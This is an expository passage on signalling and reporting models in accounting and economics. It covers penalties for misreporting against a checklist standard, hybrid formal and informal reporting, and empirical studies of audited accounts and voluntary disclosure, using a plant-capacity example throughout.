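In ordinary talk, any manager can report "good" without penalty. Under the standard, the penalty for a given report depends on the manager's site. When b = 0.1 and c = 0.25, a manager who raises his report from 74,000 to 85,000 units gets a plant of 50,000 instead of 40,000. If his site warrants 50,000, the higher report adds 0.017 to his penalty and the larger plant is worth 0.030 to him, so he raises his report. If his site warrants 40,000, the higher report adds 0.023 and the larger plant is worth only 0.010, so he does not. Headquarters can therefore tell the two managers apart by their reports.

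A penalty for misleading the principal would not have this effect by itself. Bertomeu and Cheynel model such a penalty as depending on the gap between what the principal believes after the report and what the agent knows. It brings the agent's interests closer to hers, but if departing from the literal standard has no direct consequence for him, he cares about his words only through the beliefs they create. His reports are then cheap talk again and can convey only ranges. In enforcement, a fine that applied only when someone was misled would never fall on the managers below the pool, because their exaggeration deceives nobody. Bertomeu and Cheynel observe that the US securities regulator can penalise a material misstatement without showing that investors relied on it, whereas damages awarded at trial typically depend on the loss it caused.

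A charge that depends only on the report can also separate managers, because those in better conditions gain more from a larger plant. Kartik cites work by David Austen-Smith and Jeffrey Banks on agents who prove their claims through such charges, or "burning money". In the capacity example, the charge would have to be 2b times the capacity requested, which averages 0.10 when b = 0.1. With c = 0.25 and a form long enough to tell every manager apart, the penalties average 0.028, because they depend on how far the report is from the facts rather than on the size of the request.

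## What if the reference point is noisy or known only to the agent?

So far, an honestly completed checklist has given a score equal to θ, but few standards are that accurate. A checklist may deduct points for an old warehouse that no longer matters, or award them for a supplier who is about to close, so two sites that deserve the same plant can get different scores. The manager also knows his site's honest score, while headquarters sees only the figure he reports. Bertomeu sees the same arrangement among financial analysts, who justify price targets with their own valuation models, and auditors, who assign risk ratings from internal checklists.

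A heavier penalty gave headquarters better information when the score was exact. If the score is noisy, a manager who keeps strictly to it also passes on its errors, so headquarters can learn more when enforcement is weak.

### A checklist with errors

The clearest version of Bertomeu's model replaces the uniform scale with a bell curve. The state θ has mean zero and standard deviation σθ, and the honest score is

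z = βθ + σε,

where ε is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, unrelated to θ. The number β measures how strongly the score responds to conditions, and σ measures the size of its errors. The manager still wants θ + b and pays a penalty that grows with the square of r − z. Reports have no upper or lower limit. Someone other than headquarters, such as an auditor, must be able to check the honest score, unless the penalty is simply the manager's discomfort at departing from it.

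Suppose that the ideal plant size averages 50,000 units across sites, with a standard deviation of 10,000. If we measure size in tens of thousands of units, σθ is 1. Let β = 1, σ = 0.5 and b = 0.5, so that the checklist is typically wrong by 5,000 units and the manager wants 5,000 more units than headquarters does.

In the equilibrium that Bertomeu studies, the plant grows by a constant amount, α, for each unit by which the report rises. The manager balances the plant he will get against the penalty, and his best report is

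r = (αθ + cz)/(c + α²) + αb/c.

The first term mixes what he knows about the site with what the checklist prescribes. The second is his average inflation, which headquarters anticipates and subtracts. Headquarters in turn chooses the α that gives the best estimate of θ from such reports. The two conditions together require

βσθ²α² + (cσ² + cβ²σθ² − σθ²)α − cβσθ² = 0,

which has one positive solution. Headquarters' loss is the variance that remains in its estimate,

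V = c(1 − βα)σθ²/(c + α²),

and the manager's expected penalty is (α²/2c)(V + b²). The factor of one-half appears because Bertomeu halves every payoff. Halving does not change anyone's behaviour, but readers should double the penalty before comparing it with V.

| Reporting cost c | Headquarters' loss V | Typical error (units) | Average inflation (units) | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
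| Perfect compliance | 0.200 | 4,500 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.176 | 4,200 | 400 | 0.014 |
| 2 | 0.110 | 3,300 | 2,100 | 0.065 |
| 0.5 | 0.030 | 1,700 | 9,200 | 0.24 |
| 0.1 | 0.002 | 500 | 48,900 | 1.20 |

If headquarters ignored the manager, V would be 1. Perfect compliance removes four-fifths of that loss, and weak enforcement removes nearly all of it.

### Why weak enforcement tells headquarters more

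Two sites might both deserve 50,000 units, while the checklist gives one 45,000 and the other 55,000. Under perfect compliance, headquarters builds 46,000 and 54,000, because it knows that unusual scores are partly errors and gives them slightly less weight. With c = 2, the managers report 48,500 and 55,800, and headquarters builds 46,900 and 53,100. With c = 0.1, they report 98,400 and 99,300, and headquarters builds 49,500 and 50,500.

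The manager corrects the checklist because its errors hurt him too. If a good site gets a poor score, honest reporting would bring him a plant that is far too small, so he exaggerates more than usual. He exaggerates less when the score is too high, because he has less to gain. He corrects more of the error when the penalty is smaller. At c = 2 he passes on 73 per cent of the checklist's error, but at c = 0.1 he passes on 9 per cent.

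Weak enforcement also lets every manager inflate. As with an exact score, the inflation misleads nobody but still incurs the penalty. Almost all of the expected penalty comes from the manager's bias. Without bias (b = 0), the expected penalty at c = 0.1 would be about 0.01 instead of 1.20.

Unlike in ordinary talk, the bias b does not affect what headquarters learns, since it does not appear in the equations for α and V. On a scale without limits, all managers inflate their reports by the same average amount, so headquarters can subtract it.

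Delegating the decision to the manager gives a loss of b², here 0.25, so even perfect compliance does slightly better. But perfect compliance leaves a loss of 0.20 at any bias, while the loss from delegation shrinks as interests converge. When b is below about 0.45, headquarters does better to delegate than to require perfect compliance. A strong enough penalty made reporting better than delegation at any bias when the score was exact, but strengthening the penalty cannot achieve this when the score is noisy.

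Headquarters can also do better with a less responsive checklist. If β falls from 1 to 0.5 while σ stays at 0.5, the score contains less information about the site, but at c = 0.1 headquarters' loss falls from 0.0021 to 0.0006. This is because headquarters reacts about twice as strongly to each unit of the report, which gives the manager more reason to correct errors. His expected penalty quadruples to 4.8.

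Private scores also lead sites of the same quality to produce a range of reports, whereas an exact score led to a single report for each θ. Bertomeu shows that these ranges have no gaps if headquarters' response is smooth. Managers may still bunch at the top or bottom of a form that has limits. If conditions can vary only within a fixed range but the form has no limits, the most extreme reports come from extreme scores and contain hardly any exaggeration. Headquarters will not build outside the range, so a manager with a very high score gains almost nothing by adding to it.

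### What happens as the penalty vanishes

The jump at c = 0 that occurs with an exact score and an open-ended scale remains when there is noise. Under the formula, headquarters gets close to full information at any tiny positive c, while at exactly zero the report is cheap talk. The jump occurs because a penalty rules out babbling. If headquarters ignored the report, the manager would write his honest score, because he would gain nothing by departing from it. That score is informative, so headquarters should use it. Bertomeu proves that, in every smooth equilibrium of this kind, headquarters' gain over ignoring the report stays above a fixed amount however small the penalty becomes.

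The manager's expected penalty depends on the range of possible states. With the bell curve, which has no worst state, it grows without limit as c approaches zero and is about 12 at c = 0.01. If the states are bounded, the penalty approaches a finite level. In the uniform model of the earlier sections, Bertomeu's formula gives an average penalty of b, or 0.10 for b = 0.1, without any halving. This equals the average of the direct charge on requested capacity that would make managers reveal θ. When c is very small, the manager has to exaggerate so much that the score hardly affects his penalty, so the standard works like such a charge.

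Kartik's earlier paper reaches the opposite conclusion about small penalties. It lets the agent send both a cheap-talk message and a second message that carries a penalty if false, and it selects equilibria by a forward-induction refinement. Under this refinement, the principal interprets an unexpected message by considering who could have hoped to gain from sending it. As the penalty for misreporting shrinks, the outcome approaches that of pure cheap talk, with no jump.

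As in the uniform model, a form that allows no reports above 100,000 units becomes useless once the penalty is small enough. With the noisy checklist and c = 0.1, about 46 per cent of managers would want to report more than that. The jump is therefore a poor predictor of what would happen on a form with an ordinary upper limit.

### A reference that contains no information

Even a score unrelated to conditions can help headquarters. Suppose each manager privately draws a random number and is penalised for reporting anything else. A manager with a good site gains more from a larger plant than one with a poor site, so he reports further above his number. Headquarters does not know the numbers, but high reports still come more often from good sites.

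Let β = 0, σ = 1, c = 1 and b = 0.25. In one equilibrium, the manager reports 0.43θ + 0.25z + 0.43, and headquarters' loss falls from 1 to 0.25. Bertomeu calculates that this equilibrium gives the two parties the highest combined payoff. The manager would still rather be ignored, because his expected loss, on the halved scale, rises from 0.53 to 0.63.

An organisation seems unlikely to use this method. In the bell-curve model, an informative equilibrium with a constant α exists only if cσ² equals σθ² exactly. Every positive α is then an equilibrium, as is ignoring the report, so the parties also need to agree on how to read it. Bertomeu proves for more general distributions that some positive penalty supports an informative equilibrium, but the proof starts from equilibria in which headquarters barely reacts. The method also fails if every manager gains equally from a larger plant, because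 they would all depart from their numbers by the same amount.

### Who wants a stricter or more accurate standard

Headquarters always gains from smaller errors and, in this model, from weaker enforcement. Whether the manager gains depends on his bias. Weaker enforcement gives him a plant better suited to the site, which he values, but he has to inflate his report more to get it.

At c = 2, with the other numbers as before, Bertomeu's formulas give turning points at biases of about 0.32 and 1.08. Below 0.32, the manager agrees with headquarters on both questions. Between the two values, he still wants a more accurate checklist but prefers stricter enforcement, because it lets him inflate less. Above 1.08, he also prefers a less accurate checklist, because headquarters reacts less to a noisy report, which gives him less reason to inflate.

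At c = 0.1, the turning points fall to about 0.05 and 0.23 because inflation is already heavily penalised. A manager with a bias of 0.5 would then welcome both stricter enforcement and more noise. In this model, the managers who ask for stricter rules are those whose interests differ more from headquarters', so such a request is weak evidence of good faith.

Bertomeu attributes differences between private reference points to methods, judgement, the age of the data and a person's position in an institution. A firm that replaces each region's checklist with a shared one should remove some of these differences, so a common standard can be interpreted as lowering σ, the size of the errors. But the model has one agent and takes σ as given, so it leaves out the work of agreeing on a standard and the possibility that a shared checklist suits some regions badly.

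On this reading, the gain can be large. If σ falls from 0.5 to 0.25 at c = 2, headquarters' loss drops from 0.110 to 0.028, and the manager's expected penalty stays at about 0.06. To reach the same loss with the old checklist, the firm would have to weaken enforcement to c = 0.47, and the expected penalty would rise to 0.25.

### Penalising departures from the standard or penalising misleading reports

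In the model so far, the manager corrects the checklist because he cares whether the plant suits the site. Bertomeu and Cheynel start from an agent who doesn't care about this. He gains one unit for each unit by which headquarters raises its estimate of θ, whatever the conditions. He faces a penalty of (c/2)(r − z)² for departing from the standard and another of (m/2)(a − θ)² for misleading headquarters, where a is both the estimate and the plant. In their full model he observes θ imperfectly, but the main ideas are clearer if he knows it.

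If only the first penalty applies, the manager passes on all of the checklist's errors. He gains the same from exaggerating at every site, so he has no reason to exaggerate more where the score is too low. Headquarters' loss is then 0.20 in the running example, whether enforcement is strict or weak, and weaker enforcement only inflates his reports further. Weak enforcement can improve information only when the agent has some stake in the principal getting it right.

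The penalty for misleading supplies this stake. Some algebra shows how:

a − (m/2)(a − θ)² = −(m/2)(a − θ − 1/m)² + terms he cannot influence.

A manager who always wanted a larger plant now behaves like one with a bias of 1/m. Dividing his payoff by m gives Bertomeu's model again, with b = 1/m and a reporting cost of c/m. What headquarters learns therefore depends on the ratio of the two penalties, so strengthening one has the opposite effect from strengthening the other.

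With c = 4 and m = 2, the manager acts as he did with a bias of 0.5 and a reporting cost of 2. Headquarters' loss is 0.110 and inflation averages 2,100 units. Doubling the penalty for departing from the standard cuts inflation to about 1,000 units but raises the loss to 0.146. Doubling the penalty for misleading cuts the loss to 0.066 but raises inflation slightly, to 2,200 units. Inflation rises because headquarters reacts more strongly to a more informative report, which makes exaggeration more tempting.

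The manager always loses from a heavier penalty for misleading. In this example, he gains from a heavier penalty c for departing from the standard as long as m is below about 2.2. Above that value, his payoff first rises and then falls as c increases, because he has to depart from the checklist to correct its errors.

Bertomeu and Cheynel also find that the firm can get full information with lower expected penalties than under a tiny c if it penalises misleading reports very heavily and keeps a moderate penalty for departures. In the example, the best value is c = 2, and the manager's expected penalties approach 0.5. If the firm abolished the penalty for departures, he would communicate in ever finer ranges, and his expected penalties would approach 0.89. Keeping the penalty for departures is better here because the checklist is fairly accurate, with errors of 0.5. If the errors were above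 about 0.89, the firm would do better without that penalty.

Legal systems often treat the two offences together. A court may be lenient about a false statement that could not have deceived anyone, and a claim for damages is more likely to succeed after a regulator has found a factual misstatement. Bertomeu and Cheynel model this with a third penalty, (k/2)(r − z)(a − θ), which is positive when the manager has overstated his score and headquarters has overestimated the site. If this is the only penalty, the manager passes on exactly half of the checklist's error, however large k is, and headquarters' loss is 0.053.

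Combining all three penalties works better still. When k = 2√(cm), they add up to

½[√c(r − z) + √m(a − θ)]².

If headquarters' estimate is too low, the manager can now overstate by a matching amount without penalty, which lets him correct an unfairly low score. As m and k grow together, headquarters approaches full information and the manager's expected penalties fall to zero. Bertomeu and Cheynel do not propose this as a literal schedule of fines. The third term can be negative on its own, in which case the firm would reward the manager for some overstatements.

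### What the results depend on

An enforcer who penalises misleading reports must eventually learn the truth. Bertomeu and Cheynel show that if the enforcer can see only the report and the honest score, the manager again passes on all of the checklist's errors in any linear equilibrium, so the penalty for misleading adds nothing to headquarters' information. The need to learn the truth is a serious obstacle where many other shocks affect the outcome, because a court may never be able to establish what a manager should have said.

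Headquarters also needs to know the manager's motive. In an extension based on work by Paul Fischer and Robert Verrecchia, Bertomeu and Cheynel let the strength of the motive vary, unobserved by headquarters. Suppose that m = 2 and that the manager's bias still averages 5,000 units, but with a standard deviation of 5,000. Under very weak enforcement, the report reveals the plant he wants, but headquarters cannot tell how much of that reflects the site and how much reflects his bias. Its loss is 0.20. The loss is also 0.20 under very strict enforcement, because of the checklist's errors. It is lowest in between, at 0.11 with c = 1.6. Firms seldom know exactly how eager their managers are, so the advantage of very weak enforcement probably does not hold outside the basic model.

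Both papers concentrate on equilibria in which headquarters responds smoothly to the report and builds more when the report is higher. Bertomeu calls such equilibria *regular* and also requires every manager to have a single best report. In the bell-curve model, these conditions leave only the linear equilibrium. The combinations of θ and z that lead to a given report form a straight line, whose slope depends on how strongly headquarters reacts at that report. If the reaction differed between two reports, their lines would cross, and a manager at the crossing would have two best reports.

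The conditions exclude equilibria like those of Guttman and colleagues, in which many managers make the same report and the reader's response jumps at that report. Bertomeu and Cheynel acknowledge that they do not know whether some equilibrium outside the linear class would communicate more efficiently. Bertomeu's result on vanishing penalties for general distributions also rests on the strong assumption that headquarters' response approaches its full-information response as c falls, which is derived from the model only in the bell-curve case.

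The equation for α also has a negative solution, which describes a firm where headquarters treats high reports as bad news. At c = 0.1, headquarters' loss in that equilibrium is 0.998, so it learns almost nothing. The manager's expected loss is 0.69, compared with 1.33 in the equilibrium with a positive α, so he would prefer the negative one in the case where weak enforcement is supposed to make reports most informative.

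Bertomeu and Cheynel's best argument for the usual equilibrium is that people could learn it. In their model, if each side keeps adjusting to the other, they reach the linear equilibrium with a positive α whether headquarters starts by believing every report or ignoring them all. With c = 4 and m = 2, a headquarters that starts by ignoring the reports raises its α to 0.80 after one round and 0.84 after two, close to the final 0.85. The reversed convention is therefore unlikely to arise by accident, but managers could still try to bring it about.

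In some organisations, the agent can also influence the reference point before he reports. A forecaster chooses how to specify a model, and an auditor chooses which inputs go into a score. Bertomeu takes the score as given when the manager reports, so the calculations leave out any effort the manager puts into obtaining a favourable score.

Finally, the manager has to report. With c = 0.1, his expected loss is 1.33, more than twice the 0.625 he would lose if headquarters ignored him. If he could opt out before learning θ, he would do so whenever c was below about 0.24. Enforcement can still be fairly weak, since headquarters' loss at that limit is only 0.01.

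Refusal is a bigger problem once the manager knows the site. Headquarters cannot deter blank forms by assuming the worst conditions, because site conditions follow a bell curve, which has no worst state. If headquarters responded to a blank form by building the average plant, the manager of an average site with an accurate score would lose 0.125 by leaving the form blank and, at c = 0.1, about 1.3 by filling it in.

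## Should an organisation use standardised reports, informal talk or both?

A manager who fills in a checklist usually talks to headquarters as well. Financial analysts likewise publish a price target alongside a recommendation to buy, hold or sell, and auditors add a verbal assessment to a numerical risk score. Bertomeu compares this *hybrid reporting* with informal talk alone and with the standardised report alone. The best of the three depends on how far the principal's and agent's interests differ, and sometimes the choice hardly matters.

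### What a remark adds to a form

If an honestly completed checklist always gives the right score, an informal remark is useful only where the form fails. For example, Kartik's sales agent might submit his forecast and say he hopes he hasn't over-forecast as usual. His superior may learn something from the remark that isn't in the forecast.

In this model, a strict enough form makes informal talk redundant. When b = 0.1 and the reporting cost is low, at c = 0.05, the form identifies every site with θ below 0.17. Managers of all the other sites report 100,000 units, and a remark of "fair" or "good" separates those with θ below about 0.38 from the rest. As in ordinary talk, the upper range must be 4b longer than the lower one, so a remark can divide this top group only if the group covers more than 0.4 of the scale. With c = 0.25 the group covers only 0.38, so the remark adds no information.

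When the score contains errors, every report leaves some doubt, and a remark might help anywhere on the scale. In Bertomeu's hybrid, the manager learns θ and picks a label, such as "poor" or "good". He then sees his checklist score and reports a number, with the usual penalty for departing from the score. Headquarters learns from the label which range θ is in and uses the number to help estimate where in that range θ lies.

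In this model, the coarse category is the informal channel and the number is the standardised one. In practice it is often the other way round. An accounting rule may require firms to sort their assets into categories and penalise misclassification, while a figure that a manager mentions over lunch is cheap talk. A result in this model that favours the coarse category therefore supports informal talk and does not support mandated categories.

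### Why a number can spoil a good conversation

Headquarters may not gain from having a score as well as a label. The score changes how headquarters responds to each label, and this changes which label the manager chooses. A person deciding alone is not harmed by extra information, because she can ignore it. But Stocken (2012), in *Strategic Accounting Disclosure*, points out that David Blackwell's theorem, which underlies this reasoning, fails when several parties act strategically.

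In ordinary talk at b = 0.1, the manager at the boundary, θ = 0.3, is indifferent between 15,000 units for "poor" and 65,000 for "good". Suppose there is also a very inaccurate checklist, with a typical error of 100,000 units (σ = 1), and the manager always reports the honest score. Headquarters gives the score little weight, so after "good" an extra 10,000 units on the score adds only about 400 units to the plant. The label has a much larger effect. With a score of 50,000, headquarters builds a plant of about 15,000 units after "poor" and about 64,000 after "good".

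Even so, the score makes it safer for the manager at the boundary to say "good". His score will usually be low for a "good" site, so headquarters builds an average of 63,600 units, which is closer than 65,000 to the 40,000 he wants. He and managers in slightly worse conditions now prefer to say "good", so the boundary falls from 0.30 to 0.29 and "good" covers a wider range. The wider range raises headquarters' loss by about 0.001, and the information from the score lowers it by roughly as much.

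When interests are very close, the harm from wider labels outweighs the gain from a checklist. In the uniform model with bias b, ordinary talk supports about 1/√(2b) labels, so the average label is about √(2b) long. Within a label of length h, headquarters' remaining uncertainty has a variance of h²/12, and a checklist with a typical error of σ removes a fraction of about h²/(12σ²) of it. The gain is therefore about h⁴/(144σ²), which is proportional to b² because h is about √(2b).

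The harm from the extra width that keeps the labels credible is slightly greater than the gain, and both are proportional to b². For σ = 1, Bertomeu's formulas give a harm of 14b²/81 and a gain of 12b²/81. The manager's penalties are proportional to b³, so they shrink faster as b falls and do not affect the ranking.

Bertomeu proves that, when the bias is small enough, both parties do best with talk alone, next best with the hybrid and worst with the standardised report alone. The proof requires symmetric losses, symmetric checklist errors and a well-behaved distribution of states. The standardised report comes last because the checklist's errors cause the same loss however small the bias is, whereas the losses from talk and from the hybrid approach zero as the bias shrinks.

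### When the ranking matters

Talk and the hybrid produce nearly the same loss. At b = 0.01 and σ = 1, the loss from talk is 0.0033, and adding the checklist raises it by about 0.000002. The typical error in plant size grows by about 2 units, from roughly 5,700. In Bertomeu's numerical illustration, the gap is about a hundredth of the losses.

An advantage this small is easy to outweigh. The ranking assumes that the parties settle on the most informative labels. Even a one-in-3,000 chance that headquarters would disregard the manager's labels would make the checklist worth having as insurance. Bertomeu suggests that his result explains why some organisations rely only on informal channels. A simpler explanation is that a checklist takes work to complete and audit, and barely helps headquarters when interests are this close.

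How low the bias must be for ordinary talk to do better than the checklist depends on how accurate the checklist is. Suppose its typical error is 10,000 units (σ = 0.1) and the manager always reports the honest score. Using the score alone then leaves a loss of about 0.008, and ordinary talk does better only if the bias is below about 0.025.

At b = 0.1, adding this checklist makes the labels "poor" and "good" uninformative. A manager whose site lies on any proposed boundary between the two wants a plant 10,000 units larger than the site deserves. Saying "poor" always brings him a plant smaller than the site deserves, so it misses his ideal by more than 10,000. Saying "good" brings him one larger than the site deserves, but the score almost always keeps the excess below 20,000, so the plant is closer to his ideal. He therefore says "good" in every case. Even so, the checklist reduces headquarters'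 loss from 0.031 to 0.008.

Talk outperforms the hybrid only when the labels are narrow compared with the checklist's errors. With σ = 0.1, the average label is a third as wide as the typical error when b is about 0.0005, or 50 units on a scale of 100,000, and few managers agree with headquarters that closely.

For moderate biases, Bertomeu gives a numerical example instead of a theorem. The right plant size varies across sites with a standard deviation of 10,000 units, the checklist's errors are equally large, the manager wants 5,000 units too many, and c = 1. In the units of the bell-curve model, b = 1/2 and headquarters' loss is 1 if it ignores the manager. Talk with two labels separates only the worst tenth of sites from the rest and leaves a loss of 0.66. A third label is possible but lowers the loss only to about 0.65. Using the number alone leaves a loss of 0.28.

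The manager also prefers the number over informal talk, despite the penalties. On Bertomeu's halved scale, he loses 0.36 with the number and 0.45 with the two labels. Both parties do better with the hybrid than with either alone. Bertomeu does not establish at what bias the ranking changes, or whether it changes only once. If the bias is so large that labels convey nothing, as in the uniform model with a bias of 1/4 or more, the hybrid is the same as the number alone.

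The hybrid also depends on the manager choosing the label before he sees his score. If he saw the score first, his choice would depend on it as well as on the site. Bertomeu proves that labels could then not correspond simply to ranges of θ or to ranges of the score. More complicated labels that depend on both might still work, but he does not show that they do. He thinks the assumed order is realistic for an analyst who settles on a recommendation before working out the details of the valuation. It does not fit Kartik's sales agent, who makes his remark as he hands in the finished forecast.

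### A report that checks earlier claims

A standardised report can also improve the informal talk that comes before it. Annual accounts often appear after investors have acted on a manager's forecasts, so they may contain little news, but they can still be valuable if they show whether the forecasts were honest.

Stocken (2000), in *Credibility of Voluntary Disclosure*, studies a manager who repeatedly tells an investor something the investor cannot verify at the time. The manager's words convey nothing if the two meet only once, but if they meet repeatedly he almost always tells the truth, provided that he is patient enough, that the accounting report is good enough at exposing untruths, and that the investor judges him over a long enough period. In Alonso and Matouschek's model of a patient adviser, everyone learns the true state after each decision, whereas in Stocken's the investor relies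 on the accounting report, which may reveal it poorly.

In the capacity example, the less often exaggerations come to light, the more weight the manager must give to later decisions to stay honest. Suppose that b = 0.3, where a single conversation conveys nothing. Headquarters builds whatever the manager says is right until it catches him exaggerating, and ignores him from then on. An exaggeration gains him at most b², or 0.09, on the current plant. Losing headquarters' trust increases his loss by 1/12, or 0.083, on every later one. If exaggerations always come to light, he stays honest as long as he gives each decision at least 0.52 times the weight of the one before. The minimum rises to 0.68 if the accounts reveal only half of them, and to 0.92 if they reveal one in ten.

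Accounts can also make an honest manager look dishonest, because plants sometimes disappoint for reasons that nobody foresaw. The investor therefore needs a long record to tell exaggeration from bad luck. If such surprises typically amount to 30,000 units, a single shortfall of that size doesn't show that the manager exaggerated. Over 36 decisions, however, the surprises partly cancel out and typically average about 5,000 units, so a manager who exaggerates by 30,000 every time stands out.

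Frank Gigler and Thomas Hemmer examined the informational role of mandatory reports in 1998. Around the same time, in *Reporting on the Past*, the accounting scholar Russell Lundholm proposed adding an explicit check of past estimates to company accounts. Many figures in these accounts are estimates, such as the share of customers who will never pay. Lundholm observes that the accounts never show whether last year's estimates were accurate, and that they mix corrections to those estimates with this year's new ones.

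Suppose a firm sets aside 2 million for unpaid bills and then loses 5 million. The next year it records an expense of 7 million, of which 3 million makes up the shortfall and 4 million is the new estimate. A reader who sees only the total cannot tell whether the firm is being cautious now or was too optimistic before. Lundholm wants firms to report the accuracy of their past estimates. This would show which firms had abused their discretion and help readers decide how far to trust current figures. Firms that expected the disclosure would also estimate more carefully. He adds that regulators might then be more willing to let firms include unconventional assets in their accounts, so stricter reporting on past estimates could justify giving firms more discretion over current ones.

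### Hard and soft information

Accountants often describe the two channels as hard and soft, but they do not all mean the same thing. Iván Marinovic, who built a model of the two channels with Jeremy Bertomeu, calls information *hard* if a firm has paid to make it credible, for instance by hiring an auditor, and *soft* if the manager could manipulate it (interview in Chipman 2016). José Liberti and Mitchell Petersen, in *Information* (2019), define hard information as quantitative, easy to store and possible to pass on impersonally. A manager's unaudited sales forecast is hard by Liberti and Petersen's definition but soft by Marinovic's, which is the one that credibility depends on.

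In Marinovic and Bertomeu's model, some managers are honest and others say whatever suits them. Suppose an asset is equally likely to be worth 100 or nothing, and dishonest managers always say it is worth 100. If four managers in five are honest, investors pay 83 for an asset claimed to be worth 100. If only one in five is honest, they pay 56. If a firm can prove its asset's value for a fee of 20, a firm with a valuable asset gets 80 after the fee, so it buys the proof only when one manager in five is honest. A report that the asset is worthless needs no proof in either case, since no dishonest manager would make it.

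Marinovic also concludes that investors should be more suspicious of soft information from firms that also provide a lot of hard information, because firms that lack credibility have the most reason to pay for certification. He expects frauds to be rarer but larger where trust is high. In the example, a false claim brings in 83 in the trusting market and at most 56 in the other. He suggests this may explain the Enron and WorldCom scandals, though two cases are too few to test the idea. If he is right, the size of a fraud is a poor guide to how corrupt a market is.

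The model also predicts that making hard disclosure compulsory reduces the amount of soft information communicated. Stocken's model suggests the opposite, because its accounting reports make informal talk credible. The models differ in timing. In Marinovic and Bertomeu's model, investors receive the hard and soft reports together, as competing explanations of the same value, whereas in Stocken's the accounting report comes later and shows whether the earlier claim was true.

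Marinovic explains that if a firm reports only a total, without showing the two kinds of information separately, a dishonest manager can adjust the soft part to get the total he wants, however carefully the auditor has checked the rest. This is another reason to separate new estimates from corrections, as Lundholm proposes.

Disclosing more hard information can also change what managers do. In *The Real Costs of Financial Efficiency When Some Information Is Soft*, Alex Edmans, Mirko Heinle and Chong Huang show that disclosing more hard information, such as earnings, gives investors more information overall but leads the manager to cut intangible investment to raise earnings. A regional manager whose form records this year's output but not the training of his crews has the same incentive to cut training. The capacity model leaves this out because its state does not depend on the manager's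 actions. In Edmans and colleagues' model, a manager may also be unable to commit to disclosing less, even when that would be better for investment.

### Do mandatory reports encourage voluntary ones?

Researchers have tested these ideas on companies, which must publish accounts and may also publish forecasts. If the two are *complements*, better accounts make forecasts more useful, so firms issue more of them. If they are *substitutes*, one reduces the need for the other.

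Ball, Jayaraman and Shivakumar (2012), in *Audited financial reporting and voluntary disclosure as complements*, use the fees that a firm pays its auditor to measure how thoroughly its accounts are verified. Firms that commit to higher fees issue forecasts that are more frequent, specific, timely and accurate, and investors find these forecasts more informative. The study supports the view that audited reports and voluntary forecasts are complements, and in particular the idea that managers forecast more honestly when later accounts can be used to check their forecasts.

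However, firms choose both their audits and their forecasts, so a third factor could explain the pattern. For example, a well-run firm may take more care over both. In a summary of the working paper, Ball, Jayaraman and Shivakumar (2010) report that the risk of lawsuits does not seem to account for their findings. They also warn against applying the findings to disclosures that are not about financial results. Readers can check an earnings forecast directly against next year's accounts, but those accounts are much less useful for checking a claim that staff are well trained. The manager's judgement about his suppliers is closer to the claim about training.

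When the auditing firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after the Enron scandal, all its clients had to find new auditors. Frankel, Kalay and colleagues, in *Complementarity between Audited Financial Reporting and Voluntary Disclosure*, find that these clients issued forecasts more often afterwards. This is stronger evidence that audited reports and voluntary disclosure are complements than a comparison of audit fees, because the clients did not switch auditors to support their forecasts. But they may also have had to reassure investors who distrusted anything connected with Andersen, and that alone could have led them to disclose more.

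Hribar, Mergenthaler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Managers Issue More Voluntary Disclosure When GAAP Limits Their Reporting Discretion*, measure how much judgement managers have under GAAP, the accounting rules that US companies must follow. They count how often each standard contains the words "shall", "should" and "must", and adjust for its length and the complexity of the transactions it covers. They then weight the standards by their importance to each firm, which gives a yearly measure of how tightly the rules bind that firm.

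The tenth of firms with the least discretion issue 0.50 more forecasts a year than the tenth with the most, and are 16.6 per cent more likely to publish an earnings figure calculated by their own method. Their written discussion of results is longer but easier to read. When a new standard leaves less discretion than the one it replaces, managers make more adjustments to official earnings and are more likely to discuss the standard and the transactions it covers. Comparing firms before and after a change makes it less likely that lasting differences between them explain the results.

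In this study too, tighter accounts go with more voluntary disclosure, but here the two kinds of disclosure act as substitutes, with managers saying elsewhere what they can no longer express in the accounts. Hribar and colleagues find the increase concentrated in forecasts other than those of official earnings, which supports this interpretation. If the accounts mainly served to check forecasts, the increase should be greatest for forecasts of official earnings, because the accounts confirm those most directly.

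The relationship between lost discretion and extra disclosure is stronger where firms are better monitored and where investors want more information, and weaker where executives have incentives to manage earnings. This counts against the explanation that firms disclose more to escape the rules and mislead investors. However, the number of words such as "must" is only a rough guide to lost discretion, because a "must" can require a firm to explain a judgement as well as forbid one.

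The studies of auditing and of discretion are compatible because they measure different features of a standardised report. Ball and colleagues measure how thoroughly someone checks the figures, and Hribar and colleagues measure how much the figures may express. These features can vary separately, since a firm could audit flexible accounts strictly or rigid ones laxly. A headquarters that makes its checklist more rigid should therefore expect its managers to make more remarks, but only checking the figures more thoroughly gives it a reason to believe those remarks.

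Standardised reports from some people can also replace informal reports from others. Breuer, Hombach and Müller (2021) find that unregulated firms voluntarily disclose less when regulated firms have to publish information, and that the reduction is greater where the regulated firms' reports reveal more about the unregulated firms. The market therefore gains less than it would if voluntary disclosure stayed the same. Similarly, a regional manager might volunteer less about demand once standard reports from neighbouring regions had given headquarters most of his information.

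## How strict and how uniform should a reporting standard be?

A headquarters that standardises its managers' reports can impose the same categories on every region or let each region keep its own. It can also set precise boundaries between categories or state a principle and leave the rest to judgement. These choices would matter even without bias, because colleagues who want the same thing still need words they both understand.

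### A shared vocabulary

Crémer, Garicano and Prat (2006), in *Language and the Theory of the Firm*, study a salesman who describes customers' problems to an engineer. Both want to solve the problems with little effort, but they can learn only a few words, so the engineer has to search through all the problems a word covers. An efficient vocabulary has narrow words for common problems and broad ones for rare problems. Suppose there are two words and three problems, one of which arises 60 per cent of the time and the others 20 per cent each. The engineer considers 1.4 problems on average if the common problem has its own word, and 1.8 if it shares a word with a rare one.

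Sobel (2016), in *Broad Terms and Organizational Codes*, assumes instead that the engineer acts on the word without searching further, and that the loss depends on how far his action is from the right one. Under the usual loss functions, each word should then cover similar states. The two models can conflict when most sites are either terrible or superb. Under the search model, both extremes may then share a word, since together they cover little of the scale. That word would be useless for choosing a capacity, because headquarters would build for 50,000 units and be wrong in both cases. Sobel's model is therefore the better guide to categories that people use to make decisions.

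For example, a firm might have two equally busy departments, each using two words to describe its sites to its own construction team. The ideal plant size is up to 50,000 units at the first department's sites and between 50,000 and 100,000 at the second's, with every size equally likely. If each department has its own categories, the first separates "small" from "large" at 25,000 units and the second at 75,000. Each word then covers a range of 25,000 units, and the loss is 0.25²/12, or about 0.005. The best common categories set the boundary at 50,000, so each word covers twice the range and the loss is four times as large, about 0.021.

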